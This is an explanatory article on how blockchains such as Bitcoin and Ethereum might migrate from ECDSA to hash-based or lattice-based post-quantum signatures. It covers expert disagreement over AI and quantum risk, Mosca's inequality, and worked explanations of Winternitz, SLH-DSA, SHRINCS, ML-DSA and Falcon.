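
### Owners who never act

If a network keeps accepting old signatures, thieves will take coins from owners who did not prepare, but if it stops, some living owners will lose access. Stellar, a payments blockchain, plans to let every account add a quantum-safe key without changing its address, and expects to finish the preparations in 2027. It cannot reach the holders of many dormant accounts, and acknowledges that "any forced cutoff requires freezing these accounts".

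Seed-phrase proofs make a freeze less severe because many owners can still unlock their coins, but they do not settle the argument over freezing. *Post Quantum Recovery Of Hashed Addresses With No Confiscatory Risk* (2026) notes that Bitcoin developers generally think it impossible to guarantee that a freeze would deprive no rightful owner. In *Against Allowing Quantum Recovery of Bitcoin*, the Bitcoin engineer Lopp (2025) argued against leaving the coins to whoever can break the keys.

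### How far recovery depends on validators

Validators would need little discretion over individual claims, because every node can calculate whether Dave's backup key hashes to H or whether a proof about a seed phrase is valid. They would need judgement to decide when recovery mode should begin and, if there is a rollback, which block is the last honest one. If they disagreed on either, the chain could split, and the same coins could belong to different people on each side. Fixing the trigger in the rules beforehand removes much of that discretion, but a false alarm could then start recovery mode.

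Validators on Ethereum and Solana also use elliptic-curve signatures to vote on new blocks, so a broader break could let an attacker forge the votes needed for the recovery to take effect. *Exploring the Design Space for a Post-Quantum Public Key Registry* proposes that Ethereum's validators register hash-based keys ahead of any switch. Solana's developers plan to give validators hash-based signatures by late 2027, months after users can register backup keys. If validators' signatures were broken in between, users could have working backup keys on a network with no secure way to agree to accept them.

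## Why people who disagree about the risk agree on acting early

The public argument has mixed up how likely a break of ECDSA is with what to do about it, so the table separates the two questions. Most entries date from October 2026. Drake still thought in December that AI could expose non-quantum weaknesses in blockchain cryptography within months, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Justin Drake Says AI Could Weaken Cryptography Within Months* (2026). Green's remark about timing is from July, when Willison (2026) quoted it. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, wrote on 4 December about Anthropic's published work on lattices, so his "no immediate threat" was not about ECDSA. A dash means the October press reports quoted no advice.

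| Who | On the likelihood of a break | On what to do |
|---|---|---|
| Drake (Ethereum Foundation) | Possible, "in the worst case in months" | Calmly move funds to fresh addresses; speed up Ethereum's new signatures |
| Buterin (Ethereum) | Take the risk seriously | Don't scramble to move funds |
| Qureshi (Dragonfly) | Not immediate, but networks may have only months (4 December) | Add backup keys and a recovery mode |
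| Lindell (Coinbase) | "No evidence whatsoever" | – |
| Bourdon (Trezor) | No credible published research has undermined ECDSA | – |
| Green (Johns Hopkins) | Shares Drake's concern | The move to new algorithms is the best time for AI to get good at attacking them |
| Ben-Sasson (StarkWare) | No immediate threat from the lattice result | Prepare now; make algorithms replaceable |

None of these remarks includes a probability. The two dashes are for Drake's firmest critics, who disputed his evidence and shouldn't be counted as supporters of any particular plan. Still, Coinbase, where Lindell heads cryptography, kept about 95% of its bitcoin behind hidden public keys in May, by Glassnode's count. The exchange evidently thought this precaution was worthwhile before the debate over bunker mode began.

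Qureshi's remarks show how easily an objection to the remedy can be mistaken for doubt about the risk. On 7 October he called Drake's warning "a very sober call", and on 8 October he wrote of "cryptographic doomerism", but he was objecting to the remedy. According to Stone, he argued that moving coins protects them only until they move again, and proposed recovery mode instead. He would have had little reason to propose it if he had thought ECDSA was safe.

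### Why a small probability can be enough

People can prepare for an event without expecting it. Filippo Valsorda, who works on the cryptography packages of the Go programming language, made this argument about quantum computers in *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines* (2026), shortly after the two March papers. He wrote that engineers should ask whether they are sure a code-breaking quantum computer won't exist in 2030, not whether they are sure one will. He didn't see how a non-expert could listen to the worried experts and still put the chance below 1%.

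Cryptographers normally reject risks far smaller than 1%. A reviewer once objected to a 1 in 537 million chance that an attacker would succeed after 2⁶⁴ steps, and Valsorda agreed. A 1% chance is about five million times larger. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because a designer can often remove a tiny risk by making a number slightly longer, while a blockchain needs years to change its signatures.

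Valsorda's argument is weaker for AI than for quantum computers. Experts know what a quantum attack on ECDSA would look like and are mainly estimating when somebody will build a machine that can run it. Nobody has published a comparable route for a classical attack. Even so, some of Drake's critics did not rule one out. According to Torpey, Rob Hamilton, who runs the bitcoin custody firm AnchorWatch, wanted to see real progress on the mathematics behind ECDSA before worrying, but described such an attack as something he "wouldn't say is impossible".

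A small probability justifies a precaution only if the burden is low enough. Otherwise, people would also have to take every precaution against somebody breaking hash functions one day. Quantum computers will probably force Bitcoin and Ethereum to replace ECDSA anyway, so much of the burden is unavoidable, and the possibility of an AI break mostly affects how soon they should do it.

### Mosca's inequality

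The usual rule for when to start comes from Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada. Let x be the number of years for which data must stay protected, y the number of years the migration takes, and z the number of years until somebody can break the old cryptography. An organisation is already late if

x + y > z

Suppose a hospital needs five years to replace its encryption, and its records must stay secret for ten. If someone breaks the old encryption in twelve years, the hospital should have started three years ago. A thief can copy a record just before the migration ends in year 5 and read it in year 12, although it should have stayed secret until year 15.

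For signatures, x has a different meaning. A thief who computes Alice's private key in 2032 can take only what the key still controls. The thief cannot undo a payment she made in 2027, because the network will already have settled it. For a coin, y is the time until the network accepts new signatures, and x is the further time until the owner moves the coin to a new key.

If y is three years, an exchange that moves its coins within a month is safe from any break that comes after about 3.1 years. Someone who hears of the change four years late is safe only if the break comes after more than seven years. For an owner who has died, x has no upper limit, so no starting date is early enough to protect the coins.

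If z is a few months, as in Drake's worst case, a three-year migration will be late even if it starts today, and only measures that take weeks can help. Starting the full migration early helps if the break comes after that migration is finished but before one started later would have been.

This example uses invented numbers. Developers need three years to migrate and can start now or in two years. The chance of a quantum break in the next three years is 5%, the AI and quantum risks are independent, and the yearly risk of each stays constant. Nothing is protected until the migration ends, and a break before then costs holders $100 billion.

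| Chance of an AI break within three years | Chance of either break before the end, starting now | The same, starting in two years | Average saving from starting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 8.2% | $3.2 billion |
| 2% | 6.9% | 11.2% | $4.3 billion |
| 10% | 14.5% | 23.0% | $8.5 billion |
| 20% | 24.0% | 36.7% | $12.7 billion |

People in the bottom row think an AI break is ten times as likely as people in the 2% row do, but they gain only about three times as much from starting early, because both groups face the same quantum risk. If starting now added $1 billion to the cost, people in all four rows should start now, including those who think AI will never break ECDSA. If it added $5 billion, people in the top two rows should wait.

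Assuming a constant yearly risk probably understates the case for starting now, since the quantum risk is likely to grow over the five years. But the table also leaves out the possibility that a rushed migration might have to be redone.

### Measures that help against either kind of break

Some precautions work however the attacker solves the discrete logarithm problem, and cost little if nobody ever does.

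The easiest early step is to stop reusing addresses. Shor's algorithm and a new classical method would both need the public key, so keeping it hidden helps against both.

A registered hash-based backup key also protects against both threats, because it doesn't matter whether the thief found the old private key with a quantum computer or with ordinary computers in a data centre. The owner has to pay for a transaction and store another secret safely. Developers have to build the registry first, which is a reason to begin before users feel any urgency.

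Ben-Sasson mainly recommends what he calls crypto agility, the ability to switch algorithms without rebuilding the whole system. A blockchain can do this by labelling each key with a number for its signature scheme, so that nodes run the right check. Developers can then add a scheme under a new number and later retire an old one. Bitcoin already reserves version numbers for new address types, and Taproot used one of them. Ben-Sasson co-invented STARKs, which rely on hash functions, and his company is built on them, so he has a stake in which family of algorithms is adopted. But agility is useful whichever family that is, and he does not want the world to abandon lattice-based algorithms overnight.

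Agility can also create a weakness. If an account accepts either an old or a new signature, a thief needs to break only the weaker scheme, so adding a new scheme protects the account only once the network stops accepting the old one for it. Valsorda recalls that even the internet's much simpler move from the hash function SHA-1 to SHA-256 took a very long time and produced occasional downgrade attacks, in which an attacker gets software to fall back on the older method.

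### What haste can cost

According to Stone, Buterin has said that botched migrations have cost him more than hacks. Buterin co-founded Ethereum, so ordinary holders are unlikely to do better on average.

Mistakes in code can cost far more. Thieves drained nearly $100 million from Coldcard, a Bitcoin-only hardware wallet, without breaking ECDSA, by exploiting a fault in how it generated random numbers. A one-word change to the software had introduced the fault five years earlier, according to Unchained's *The Chopping Block*, a podcast that Qureshi co-hosts. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, found the fault in 8 minutes, and an open model with no internet access found it in 20 minutes for about $2.

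A network that rushed out new signatures would put unfamiliar code into every wallet at a time when anyone can search it for faults this cheaply. But the Coldcard case also gives developers a reason to start early. The fault survived five years of use, and a few minutes of the right kind of checking would have caught it. Starting early gives developers time to do that checking before anyone's money depends on the code. Valsorda also considers ML-DSA much easier to implement securely than the older algorithms, and expects very few bugs in it.

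Larger transactions are a more certain drawback. A simple bitcoin payment takes up about 560 of the 4 million units of space in a block. If an ML-DSA-44 signature and public key replaced the ECDSA ones and the size rules stayed the same, the payment would take up about 4,200. A full block could then hold roughly 950 such payments, compared with about 7,100 today, and fees would probably rise. With more time, engineers could look for ways to compress or combine the signatures. Valsorda had drafted an article advising people to do this, but dropped the idea when the March papers convinced him there was no longer time. He now recommends putting the large signatures into systems designed for small ones.

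Haste could also commit a network to the wrong scheme. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos had found a better attack on HAWK, a post-quantum signature that experts had studied for years and that had reached the third round of a NIST selection process. The model needed about 60 hours and $100,000, according to Mandich (2026) in *The Era of Mathematical Zero Days*, a blog post for the security company Qrypt. If a blockchain had adopted HAWK that spring, every owner might have had to migrate again. But HAWK was only a candidate, so a network that kept to NIST's finished standards would have avoided the problem.

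Green was optimistic that week. He thought there could be no better time for AI to get good at attacking new cryptographic algorithms, because the world is only now moving to them and the ones that survive will deserve more confidence. He made an exception for the possibility that AI undermines all the hard problems cryptographers rely on.

Anatoly Yakovenko, a co-founder of Solana, fears that AI could break post-quantum signatures before the industry has hardened them. To guard against choosing a scheme that later fails, he proposes that wallets support accounts that need valid signatures under two of three different schemes, according to BeInCrypto's *Solana's Founder Warns AI Could Crack Post-Quantum Cryptography Schemes*. If each scheme has an independent 5% chance of failing, an account that relies on one scheme has a 5% chance of becoming vulnerable. The chance rises to about 14% if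 the account accepts any one of the three, but falls to 0.7% if it requires two. The benefit shrinks if two of the schemes rest on similar mathematics, since one discovery could break both. Each payment also has to carry two signatures.

Valsorda opposes most designs that combine an old signature with a post-quantum one, because agreeing on the combinations would use up scarce time. He makes an exception for systems that can already handle several signatures from different keys, as Bitcoin can. He wrote this months before the HAWK result, and that result makes Yakovenko's kind of insurance look more worthwhile than it did in the spring.

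### Where the agreement ends

The two sides agree on work that takes little effort, is easy to reverse, or is necessary anyway because of quantum computers. Developers can write and test post-quantum software, build backup registries, and make signature schemes replaceable, and users can use a new address for each payment. Neither Lindell nor Bourdon argued against any of these steps in October, though neither has publicly endorsed the whole list.

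People stop agreeing when a measure is very disruptive or hard to undo. Drake wants the biggest holders to move existing coins now, while Buterin warns against a scramble. Developers also disagree about which scheme to make the default, when nodes should stop accepting ECDSA, whether to freeze coins that nobody moves, and how much other work to postpone, as Ethereum has with some planned features. Those decisions depend heavily on whether the chance of an AI break is 2% or 20%. Registering a backup key that is never needed wastes only a small fee, but owners could lose everything if their old keys stop working before they hear about the change.

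## Hash-based signatures and why the warning favoured them

Drake wants Bitcoin and Ethereum to replace ECDSA with signatures whose security rests only on a hash function. On 2 December 2026, EconoTimes reported that he considered algebraic cryptography, including elliptic curves and lattices, particularly vulnerable to advances in AI. He put RSA first among the major targets and discrete logarithms next. Hash-based signatures use no algebra of this kind and are older than elliptic-curve cryptography. Their main drawback in practice is that the smallest ones become forgeable if the signer uses the same key twice.

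### A signature made from hash chains

Leslie Lamport introduced the first hash-based signature in 1979, according to CertiK's *Post-Quantum Signatures, Part 1*. For each bit of the message's fingerprint, the signer picks two random secrets, one for 0 and one for 1, and publishes the hashes of both. To sign, the signer reveals the secret that matches each bit, and anyone can hash the revealed secrets and compare the results with the published hashes. With a 128-bit fingerprint and 16-byte secrets, the signature takes 2,048 bytes and the public key takes 4,096.

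Robert Winternitz suggested a more compact version. The signer starts with one random secret x and hashes it over and over:

x → H(x) → H(H(x)) → … (15 steps in all)

The start of this chain is secret and the end is public. To sign a digit m between 0 and 15, the signer reveals the value m steps along. The verifier hashes that value another 15 − m times and checks that the result matches the public end. One 16-byte value now signs four bits instead of one.

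But once the signer has revealed the value for 9, anyone can hash it once more to get the value for 10. Winternitz signatures prevent this forgery with a checksum, which the signer also signs.

Suppose Alice signs a toy fingerprint with only two digits, 9 and 4. The checksum adds up how far each digit is from 15:

(15 − 9) + (15 − 4) = 17

The number 17 has two digits in base 16, 1 and 1, so Alice needs two more chains. A forger, Mallory, wants to turn Alice's signature into one for the digits 10 and 4.

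| Chain | Digit Alice signed | Steps left for the verifier | Digit Mallory needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message, first digit | 9 | 6 | 10 |
| Message, second digit | 4 | 11 | 4 |
| Checksum, first digit | 1 | 14 | 1 |
| Checksum, second digit | 1 | 14 | 0 |

Mallory can move the top chain forward by hashing once. But the checksum for 10 and 4 is only 16, which is written 1 and 0, so he also has to move the bottom chain back a step, which means running the hash function backwards. The same obstacle stops every other forgery, because raising a message digit lowers the checksum, and a lower number always has at least one smaller digit.

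A real fingerprint of 128 bits has 32 base-16 digits. Its checksum can be at most 32 × 15 = 480, which takes three digits, so the signer needs 35 chains. At 16 bytes per chain, the signature is 560 bytes long, the figure Resch (2026) gave Bitcoin's developers in May in *One Time Signatures as an Advantage?*. The public key can be a single 16-byte hash of all 35 chain ends, since the verifier recomputes the ends anyway.

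Longer chains make the signature smaller but slower. With base-256 digits, 18 chains and 288 bytes are enough, but the chains contain about nine times as many steps.

### Signing twice with a one-time key

Suppose Alice later uses the same four chains to sign the digits 3 and 12. The checksum is 15, written 0 and 15. Mallory now has two values from each chain and can start from the earlier one, so his starting points are the digits 3, 4, 0 and 1. He can sign any message whose digits, including the checksum's, are all at least that high. For example, 5 and 8 have the checksum 17, written 1 and 1, so he can forge that signature without reversing the hash function.

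After Alice's first signature, Mallory cannot forge a signature for any of the other 255 possible messages, but after her second he can forge signatures for 145 of the remaining 254.

The full-size scheme also fails if the same 35 chains are used for two signatures, though the failure is less obvious. By a rough estimate, a thief who has seen both signatures could forge a signature for about one in a million random fingerprints. The thief could vary some detail of a transaction until its fingerprint is one they can sign, which would take a laptop about a second.

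### Many one-time keys under one public key

A key that works only once is awkward for an address, which may receive money many times. Ralph Merkle solved this by joining many one-time keys in a tree of hashes. With eight keys, the signer hashes each public key, then hashes the eight results in pairs to get four, then two, then one. This final hash, called the root, becomes the lasting public key.

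To sign with key 5, the signer attaches three hashes to the one-time signature: one for key 6, one for keys 7 and 8 together, and one for keys 1 to 4 together. The verifier combines them in order and checks that the result is the root. Doubling the number of keys adds only one hash, or 16 bytes. A tree with about a million keys therefore adds 320 bytes to each signature, for a total of 880. This is close to the 900 bytes that Resch gives for XMSS, the best-known scheme of this type.

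XMSS is stateful, meaning the signer has to keep count of the one-time keys it has used, and that count must never go backwards. Restoring an ordinary backup can set it back. Suppose Alice's phone saves a backup on Monday, when key 3 is next. On Tuesday she makes a payment with key 3, and on Wednesday she loses the phone and restores Monday's backup. Key 3 is next again, so her next payment from that address reuses it. Both signatures are on a public ledger, where thieves can search for reused keys automatically and then take whatever is still at the address.

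In an online discussion of the idea, the pseudonymous developer conduition raised other ways this could happen. Owners might load the same seed phrase onto two devices or clone a whole computer. A badly timed power cut might cause a hardware wallet to lose the record of its last signature. Some users of Lightning, a network for fast bitcoin payments, have already lost coins by restoring outdated records. Because of this danger, NIST approved XMSS in 2020 only for hardware that prevents its keys from being copied out.

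### Signing without a counter

SLH-DSA, NIST's hash-based standard, needs no counter. The version with the smallest signatures has 2⁶³ signing positions, and a hash involving the message determines which one to use.

Nobody could build a single tree that large, so SLH-DSA stacks seven layers of small trees with 512 keys each. The root of the top tree is part of the public key. Each Winternitz key signs the root of one tree in the layer below, and the signer computes only the seven trees that lead to the chosen position. A Winternitz key may sign many times, but it always signs the same root, so the repeated signatures reveal nothing new.

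Two messages might still reach the same position at the bottom by chance. For that reason the bottom positions hold few-time keys, called FORS keys. Each one consists of 14 sets of 4,096 secrets. The message's hash selects one secret from each set, and the signer reveals those 14. If the same position signs twice, a forger knows at most two secrets in each set. The chance that a random message needs only known secrets is then

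(2/4096)¹⁴ = 2⁻¹⁵⁴

Accidental reuse therefore weakens the key only slightly. The extra safety makes the signature much larger:

| Part of an SLH-DSA-128s signature | Hash values | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Random value mixed into the message | 1 | 16 |
| 14 few-time secrets, each with a 12-hash path | 182 | 2,912 |
| 7 Winternitz signatures of 35 chains | 245 | 3,920 |
| 7 tree paths of 9 hashes | 63 | 1,008 |
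| Total | 491 | 7,856 |

That is almost nine times the size of the XMSS signature above, partly because NIST requires one key to be safe for 2⁶⁴ signatures. Nick calculates in *OP_CHECKSHRINCS* that a limit of 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, would cut the size by 26%. At Bitcoin's current block sizes, an owner would have to sign nonstop for hundreds of years to reach even the lower limit.

### How SHRINCS combines the two

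Most Bitcoin users need far fewer than a trillion signatures from one key, and only one or two if they follow the usual advice to use each address once. Researchers at the Bitcoin technology company Blockstream proposed SHRINCS, which takes advantage of this by putting a small stateful tree and a stateless scheme under a single public key. A wallet normally signs with the tree, but switches to the stateless scheme if it loses track of how many signatures it has made.

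Press reports have confused the dates of the different versions of SHRINCS. *Hash-based Signature Schemes for Bitcoin* (Kudinov and Nick, 2025) first described the idea in an appendix in early December 2025. Nick (2025) explained it more fully in *SHRINCS* on 11 December. On 26 August 2026, conduition (2026) announced the first complete specification to Bitcoin's developers in *SHRINCS*, on behalf of a working group of eight. EconoTimes' *Blockstream Update Highlights SHRINCS Draft on Bitcoin-Dev Mailing List* (2026) gives the same date.

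The November document is a separate security analysis by Mikhail Kudinov. CoinLab's *SHRINCS researchers publish draft post-quantum security analysis* (2026) dates it to 18 November, with wording changes the next day. On 19 November, *Bitcoin Researchers Draft SHRINCS Post-Quantum Scheme* (2026), from the AI-written Basis Desk, presented the August specification as new and reported that its authors still had to complete a security proof, although a draft of that proof was already public.

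The tree in the December design is lopsided. The first one-time key sits one step below the root, the second sits two steps below, and so on. An ordinary tree with 1,024 keys would add ten hashes to every signature, whereas this one adds a single hash to the first signature and two to the second. In bytes, signature number q from a given key takes

292 + 16q + 16

which is 324 bytes for the first signature and 340 for the second. After the tenth, the lopsided tree is worse than the ordinary one. Owners who reuse addresses would therefore pay slightly higher fees each time, which gives them a reason to stop. The growth would also affect people who collect many payments at one address. Under Bitcoin's present rules each of those payments needs its own signature when the owner spends it, so combining twenty of them would use up twenty one-time keys.

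The 292 bytes in the formula are a Winternitz signature with base-256 digits and no checksum chains. The signer adds a counter to the message and changes it until the digits of their combined fingerprint add up to a fixed total. Mallory still cannot raise a digit, because the total would then be wrong. With 32 base-16 digits and the most likely total, the search takes only about 65 tries on average.

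The working group made SHRINCS faster but larger:

| | December 2025 design | August 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest everyday signature | 324 bytes | 548 bytes |
| Fallback signature | About 3,000 to 8,000 bytes | 5,777 bytes |
| Fallback signatures allowed per key | 2²⁰ | 2⁴⁰ |
| Shape of the stateful tree | Lopsided | Any |

According to Basis Desk, everyday signatures can grow to 4,619 bytes, depending on the tree. The August fallback follows SLH-DSA's algorithms with different parameters. The whole design relies on a single hash function, SHA-256, with shortened outputs. Bitcoin already uses SHA-256 to mine and link blocks, so the network would not have to trust any new mathematics.

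### Keeping count on a hardware wallet

SHRINCS allows only the device that generated a key to use that key's compact signatures. Suppose Carol, the freelancer with 10 BTC, has a hardware wallet that supports the scheme. The wallet generates her key, starts its signature count at zero and signs her first payment in 548 bytes. If the wallet then breaks, she types her seed phrase into a replacement. The replacement cannot recover the old count, so it marks the count as lost and uses the 5,777-byte fallback for that key from then on. Carol pays the higher fee once, to move her coins to a new key generated by the replacement.

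In the original design, she would also need to write down a new seed phrase for the new key. To avoid this, Nick later proposed that each device pick a random public identifier and hash it with one permanent master seed to get its own keys. Carol would back up the master seed once and could store the identifiers anywhere, even online, because they don't need to be secret.

The rule works well for hardware wallets, which can keep the count where the owner can't overwrite it. Nick points out that the count is visible in the signatures, so the app on Carol's phone could also check for a repeat before it broadcasts a payment. Desktop wallets are harder to protect. One suggestion is to store a fingerprint of the current count in the computer's security chip so that the wallet could detect when somebody had restored an old disk, but two payments signed at the same moment could still use the same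 count. Nick would instead give phones and desktops a purely stateless scheme, with signatures of about 4,500 bytes.

Blockstream's researchers have also designed an extension, SHRIMPS, for people who expect to replace their devices. It adds a signing path that several backup devices can share, with medium-sized signatures of roughly 3,000 bytes. If those devices together sign more than the planned 1,000 or so times, the key's security "degrades gradually", according to *SHRIMPS*.

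Some owners could rarely use the compact path. The developer Antoine Riard replied to conduition's announcement that Lightning users and others may need to copy ready-made transactions to many servers, which cannot easily share a count. These users would have to use the 5,777-byte signatures and, by his estimate, set aside about 90 times as much money for fees.

SHRINCS also has no equivalent of extended public keys, because hashes cannot be added together the way points on an elliptic curve can. Shops and wallet apps would lose the convenience of these keys, but a thief could no longer use a leaked one to get into a whole wallet.

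### The security analysis

The November analysis is an attempt to prove that anyone who can forge a SHRINCS signature can also break SHA-256 in some specific way. Against an attacker with ordinary computers, the proof guarantees between 121.4 and 122.7 bits of security, which is roughly 40 to 100 times less work than the 128-bit target. Against quantum computers, the guarantee holds only up to about 2⁵⁸ to 2⁵⁹ hash evaluations. These figures are lower limits on an attacker's work, and no published attack comes close to them.

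A quantum limit near 2⁶⁴ is harder to reach than it may sound, because the steps are slow and the attacker has to take most of them one after another. *Hash-Based Signatures for Bitcoin's Post-Quantum Future*, by Kudinov and Nick, estimates that a real attack would need about 2⁷⁸ sequential operations. Extra machines help little, because a hundred give only a tenfold speed-up. Nick calculated that if a quantum computer could perform 2⁶⁴ operations in a decade, an attacker would need 268 million such computers running for ten years.

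The proof still rests on three conjectures. The first is that the search for a suitable counter always succeeds within 65,536 tries, which looks safe given how often a try works. The second puts a limit on how well an attacker could tell whether a given input to the hash function shares its output with any other input. The third is that a result proved for idealised hash functions also holds for real ones.

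The analysis also found a gap in an earlier proof for SPHINCS+, the design behind SLH-DSA. Proofs of this type describe a program that would use a successful forger to break the hash function. In the earlier proof, that program has to rebuild the entire stack of trees, which takes more than 2⁷² hashes at SLH-DSA's size, but the theorem did not count this work. With the work counted, the theorem could not guarantee that a forger's chance of success was below about 1 in 2⁵². The analysis corrects the accounting, but the corrected proof relies on one of the conjectures.

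A security proof had needed repair before. *Security analysis of the W-OTS+ signature scheme*, submitted in 2020 by Kudinov, Kiktenko and Fedorov, described a flaw in the original proof for the variant of Winternitz signatures that SPHINCS+ uses. In a public notice, Kudinov and colleagues explained that the proof for the older SPHINCS scheme did not have the flaw but gave less security for the same parameters. In both cases the mistake was in the proof and did not lead to a way of forging signatures. But experts had accepted both proofs, which is a good reason to be careful with a new and very long one.

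The working group's August announcement carried the warning "Do NOT use in production" and listed missing pieces, including test data and an optimised implementation. The November papers say that "a proof of this size can have mistakes" and ask for review of the statements, the proofs and the figures. A volunteer has begun to translate the papers into Lean so that a computer can check them, but as of November nobody had reviewed that work either. CoinLab noted that even a correct proof would not cover software bugs or a wallet that loses count.

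### Whether hashes are safer from AI mathematics

Hash-based signatures need fewer assumptions than the alternatives. ECDSA and the lattice schemes also hash the message before signing it, so if a thief could find two messages with the same hash, a signature on one would be valid for the other. Those schemes therefore need a secure hash function and a second hard problem, while a hash-based scheme needs only the hash function. John Rompel proved in 1990 that secure signatures exist if and only if there are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If AI showed that no such functions exist, no signature scheme would be safe.

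Neither Rompel's theorem nor any other known result proves that SHA-256 is hard to reverse. Its security is therefore an assumption, like the hardness of the discrete logarithm problem. Relying on fewer assumptions also means that more depends on the one that is left.

The argument from structure is that hash functions have less mathematical regularity for an attacker to exploit. SHA-256 has nothing like the orderly addition of points on a curve. It scrambles its input in 64 steps that mix addition, bit rotation and logical operations, which its designers combined to avoid leaving any simple mathematical pattern. A new theorem about curves or lattices would probably not help an attacker break it.

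However, unstructured hash functions have failed before. Researchers published collisions (pairs of inputs with the same output) for the hash function MD5 in 2004 and for SHA-1 in 2017. They found them by tracking small differences through the functions' steps, without any major algebraic insight. In 2024 a team published a collision for a version of SHA-256 reduced to 31 of its 64 steps. An AI that is good at long, intricate searches might well extend such results.

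These failures would do less damage to hash-based signatures than they seem to. The signer mixes a random value into the message, so a thief cannot prepare a collision in advance. The thief must instead find an input that gives a particular output, which is much harder. MD5 is 35 years old and broken for other purposes, yet the best published method for doing this to it takes about 2¹²³ steps, compared with 2¹²⁸ for guessing. This record is better evidence for hash-based signatures than the general claim that hashes lack structure.

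One of the autumn's AI results should worry people who rely on a lack of structure for security. 3-SAT has no algebraic pattern in general, yet OpenAI's model found an unexpectedly fast algorithm for it. Reversing SHA-256 can be written as a 3-SAT problem, but the formula would have tens of thousands of variables. With n = 50,000 variables, the algorithm would have to finish in fewer than about 2^(0.0026n) steps to beat guessing. The refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis does not establish anything close to that speed at this size.

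Anthropic and OpenAI recommended NIST's post-quantum standards in December, so people who know the secret findings apparently still trust the hash-based SLH-DSA. But the standards also include the lattice-based ML-DSA, so the recommendation does not favour hashes over lattices.

The choice of hash function also matters. Poseidon, designed for zero-knowledge proofs, treats its input as numbers modulo a prime and repeatedly adds constants, raises the numbers to a small power and multiplies them by a fixed matrix. A proof can describe one Poseidon hash with a few hundred equations, while SHA-256 needs tens of thousands. This also gives an attacker a compact system of equations to solve. The Ethereum Foundation has offered rewards for breaking weakened versions of Poseidon, and researchers have claimed some of them.

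A signature scheme built on Poseidon would therefore be hash-based but would lose part of the protection Drake wants. EconoTimes described his proposal for Ethereum in December as using Keccak for signatures. Keccak is an older hash function without Poseidon's arithmetic, and Ethereum already uses it for addresses.

For most owners, mistakes in keeping count are probably a bigger danger than a mathematical break of SHA-256. Nick argues that a careless owner endangers only themselves, whereas a broken scheme would endanger the whole network. That holds for individual mistakes. But if a popular hardware wallet shipped with a faulty counter, many of its customers could be exposed at once, much as Coldcard's were.

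## Lattice-based signatures and the choice between the two families

Lattice-based signatures need no counter, so restoring an old backup cannot expose anyone's coins. Falcon, the most compact of the leading schemes, takes up about a fifth as much space as SLH-DSA, counting the public key. But users have to trust a hard problem as well as the hash function, and that problem has the kind of algebraic structure that worries Drake. Buterin has a similar concern. In October he forecast that the concrete security of lattices, meaning the cost of an attack at the key sizes people use, might fall substantially within two years.

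### Short vectors and noisy equations

A lattice is an endless, regular grid of points. For example, the arrows (13, 13) and (18, 19) define a lattice made up of every point you can reach from the origin by adding or subtracting whole copies of them.

The short-vector problem is to find the lattice point nearest the origin, other than the origin itself. The two arrows are long and point in nearly the same direction, so the answer is not obvious:

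3 × (13, 13) − 2 × (18, 19) = (3, 1)

No other lattice point is closer. Another short arrow leads to (−1, 4), and together the two short arrows generate the same lattice as the two long ones. Someone who knows the short arrows can easily produce long ones. In two dimensions, an eighteenth-century method also makes it easy to recover the short arrows from the long ones. But the lattices used in cryptography have hundreds of dimensions or more, and the number of steps the best known methods for general lattices need grows exponentially with the dimension.

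Learning with errors is a problem about equations that are slightly wrong. Suppose Alice has two secret numbers, x and y, and publishes two equations in which only the remainder after division by 17 counts:

4x + 7y ≈ 14

9x + 2y ≈ 4

Each right-hand side may be off by 1. Alice's secret is x = 3 and y = 5, which gives 13 and 3. Someone who treats the equations as exact gets the useless answer x = 0 and y = 2. With two unknowns, an attacker can try all nine combinations of errors and use a few more equations to see which one fits. ML-DSA-44 has 1,024 unknowns and 1,024 equations, with errors from −2 to 2, so there are more than 10⁷⁰⁰ combinations.

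The two problems are closely related. The exact right-hand sides for all possible secrets form a lattice, and the published numbers are the coordinates of a point just off it. An attacker who could find the nearest lattice point would learn the secret.

### How ML-DSA and Falcon sign

ML-DSA, which its designers called Dilithium, follows the same pattern as Schnorr signatures. The public key stands for a large grid of random numbers, A, and a list of numbers

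t = As + e

where s and e are secret lists of small numbers. Working out s from A and t is learning with errors. To sign, the wallet picks a random list y of fairly small numbers, computes Ay and keeps only the leading digits. It hashes those digits together with the message to get a challenge, c, and then computes

z = y + cs

If any number in z is too large, z might reveal something about s, so the wallet discards it and starts again with a new y. Signing with ML-DSA-44 takes about four attempts on average. The signature consists of z, c and a short hint about rounding.

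The verifier computes Az − ct, which equals Ay − ce. Because c and e are small, this has the same leading digits as Ay after the verifier applies the hint, and hashing those digits with the message gives c again. The verifier also requires z to be short, because otherwise anyone could use ordinary algebra to find a z that passes this test. Finding a short one without knowing s is a version of the short-vector problem.

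In Falcon, which NIST plans to standardise as FN-DSA, the private key is a set of short vectors that define a lattice, and the public key describes the same lattice without revealing those vectors. The wallet hashes the message to a point in space, and the signature is a lattice point close to it.

Suppose a message hashes to (6, 6) in the small lattice above. In terms of the short arrows, (6, 6) is about 2.3 copies of (3, 1) plus 0.9 copies of (−1, 4). Rounding to 2 and 1 gives the lattice point (5, 6), which is 1 unit away. In terms of the long arrows, (6, 6) is about 0.46 copies of (13, 13) and none of (18, 19). Rounding gives the origin, 8.5 units away, so a forger who tries this with the public key fails. The verifier can still check the honest signature, because (5, 6) is (18, 19) − (13, 13).

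However, simple rounding is unsafe. Earlier schemes used it, and every signature leaked a little of the private key's geometry, according to Blockstream's *Falcon, Dilithium, and the Fall of Hawk*. Falcon instead picks at random among nearby points, with probabilities that do not depend on which short arrows the wallet holds. Algorand's *What is Falcon?* traces this approach to Craig Gentry, Chris Peikert and Vinod Vaikuntanathan.

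The random choice is also the hardest part to program. It uses floating-point arithmetic, which different processors can round differently. Falcon normally mixes a fresh random value into each hash, but a wallet designed to produce the same signature every time could produce different signatures for the same hash on two devices. In the small lattice, the devices could choose (5, 6) and (8, 7), which are both near (6, 6). The difference between those points is (3, 1), half of the private key.

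A version of Falcon that imitates floating-point arithmetic with whole numbers removes this risk but signs about 15 times more slowly. Blockstream considers this a worthwhile tradeoff because a wallet signs a payment only once, while every node has to check it. Checking a Falcon signature uses only whole numbers and is faster than checking an ML-DSA signature.

### Why small keys need structure

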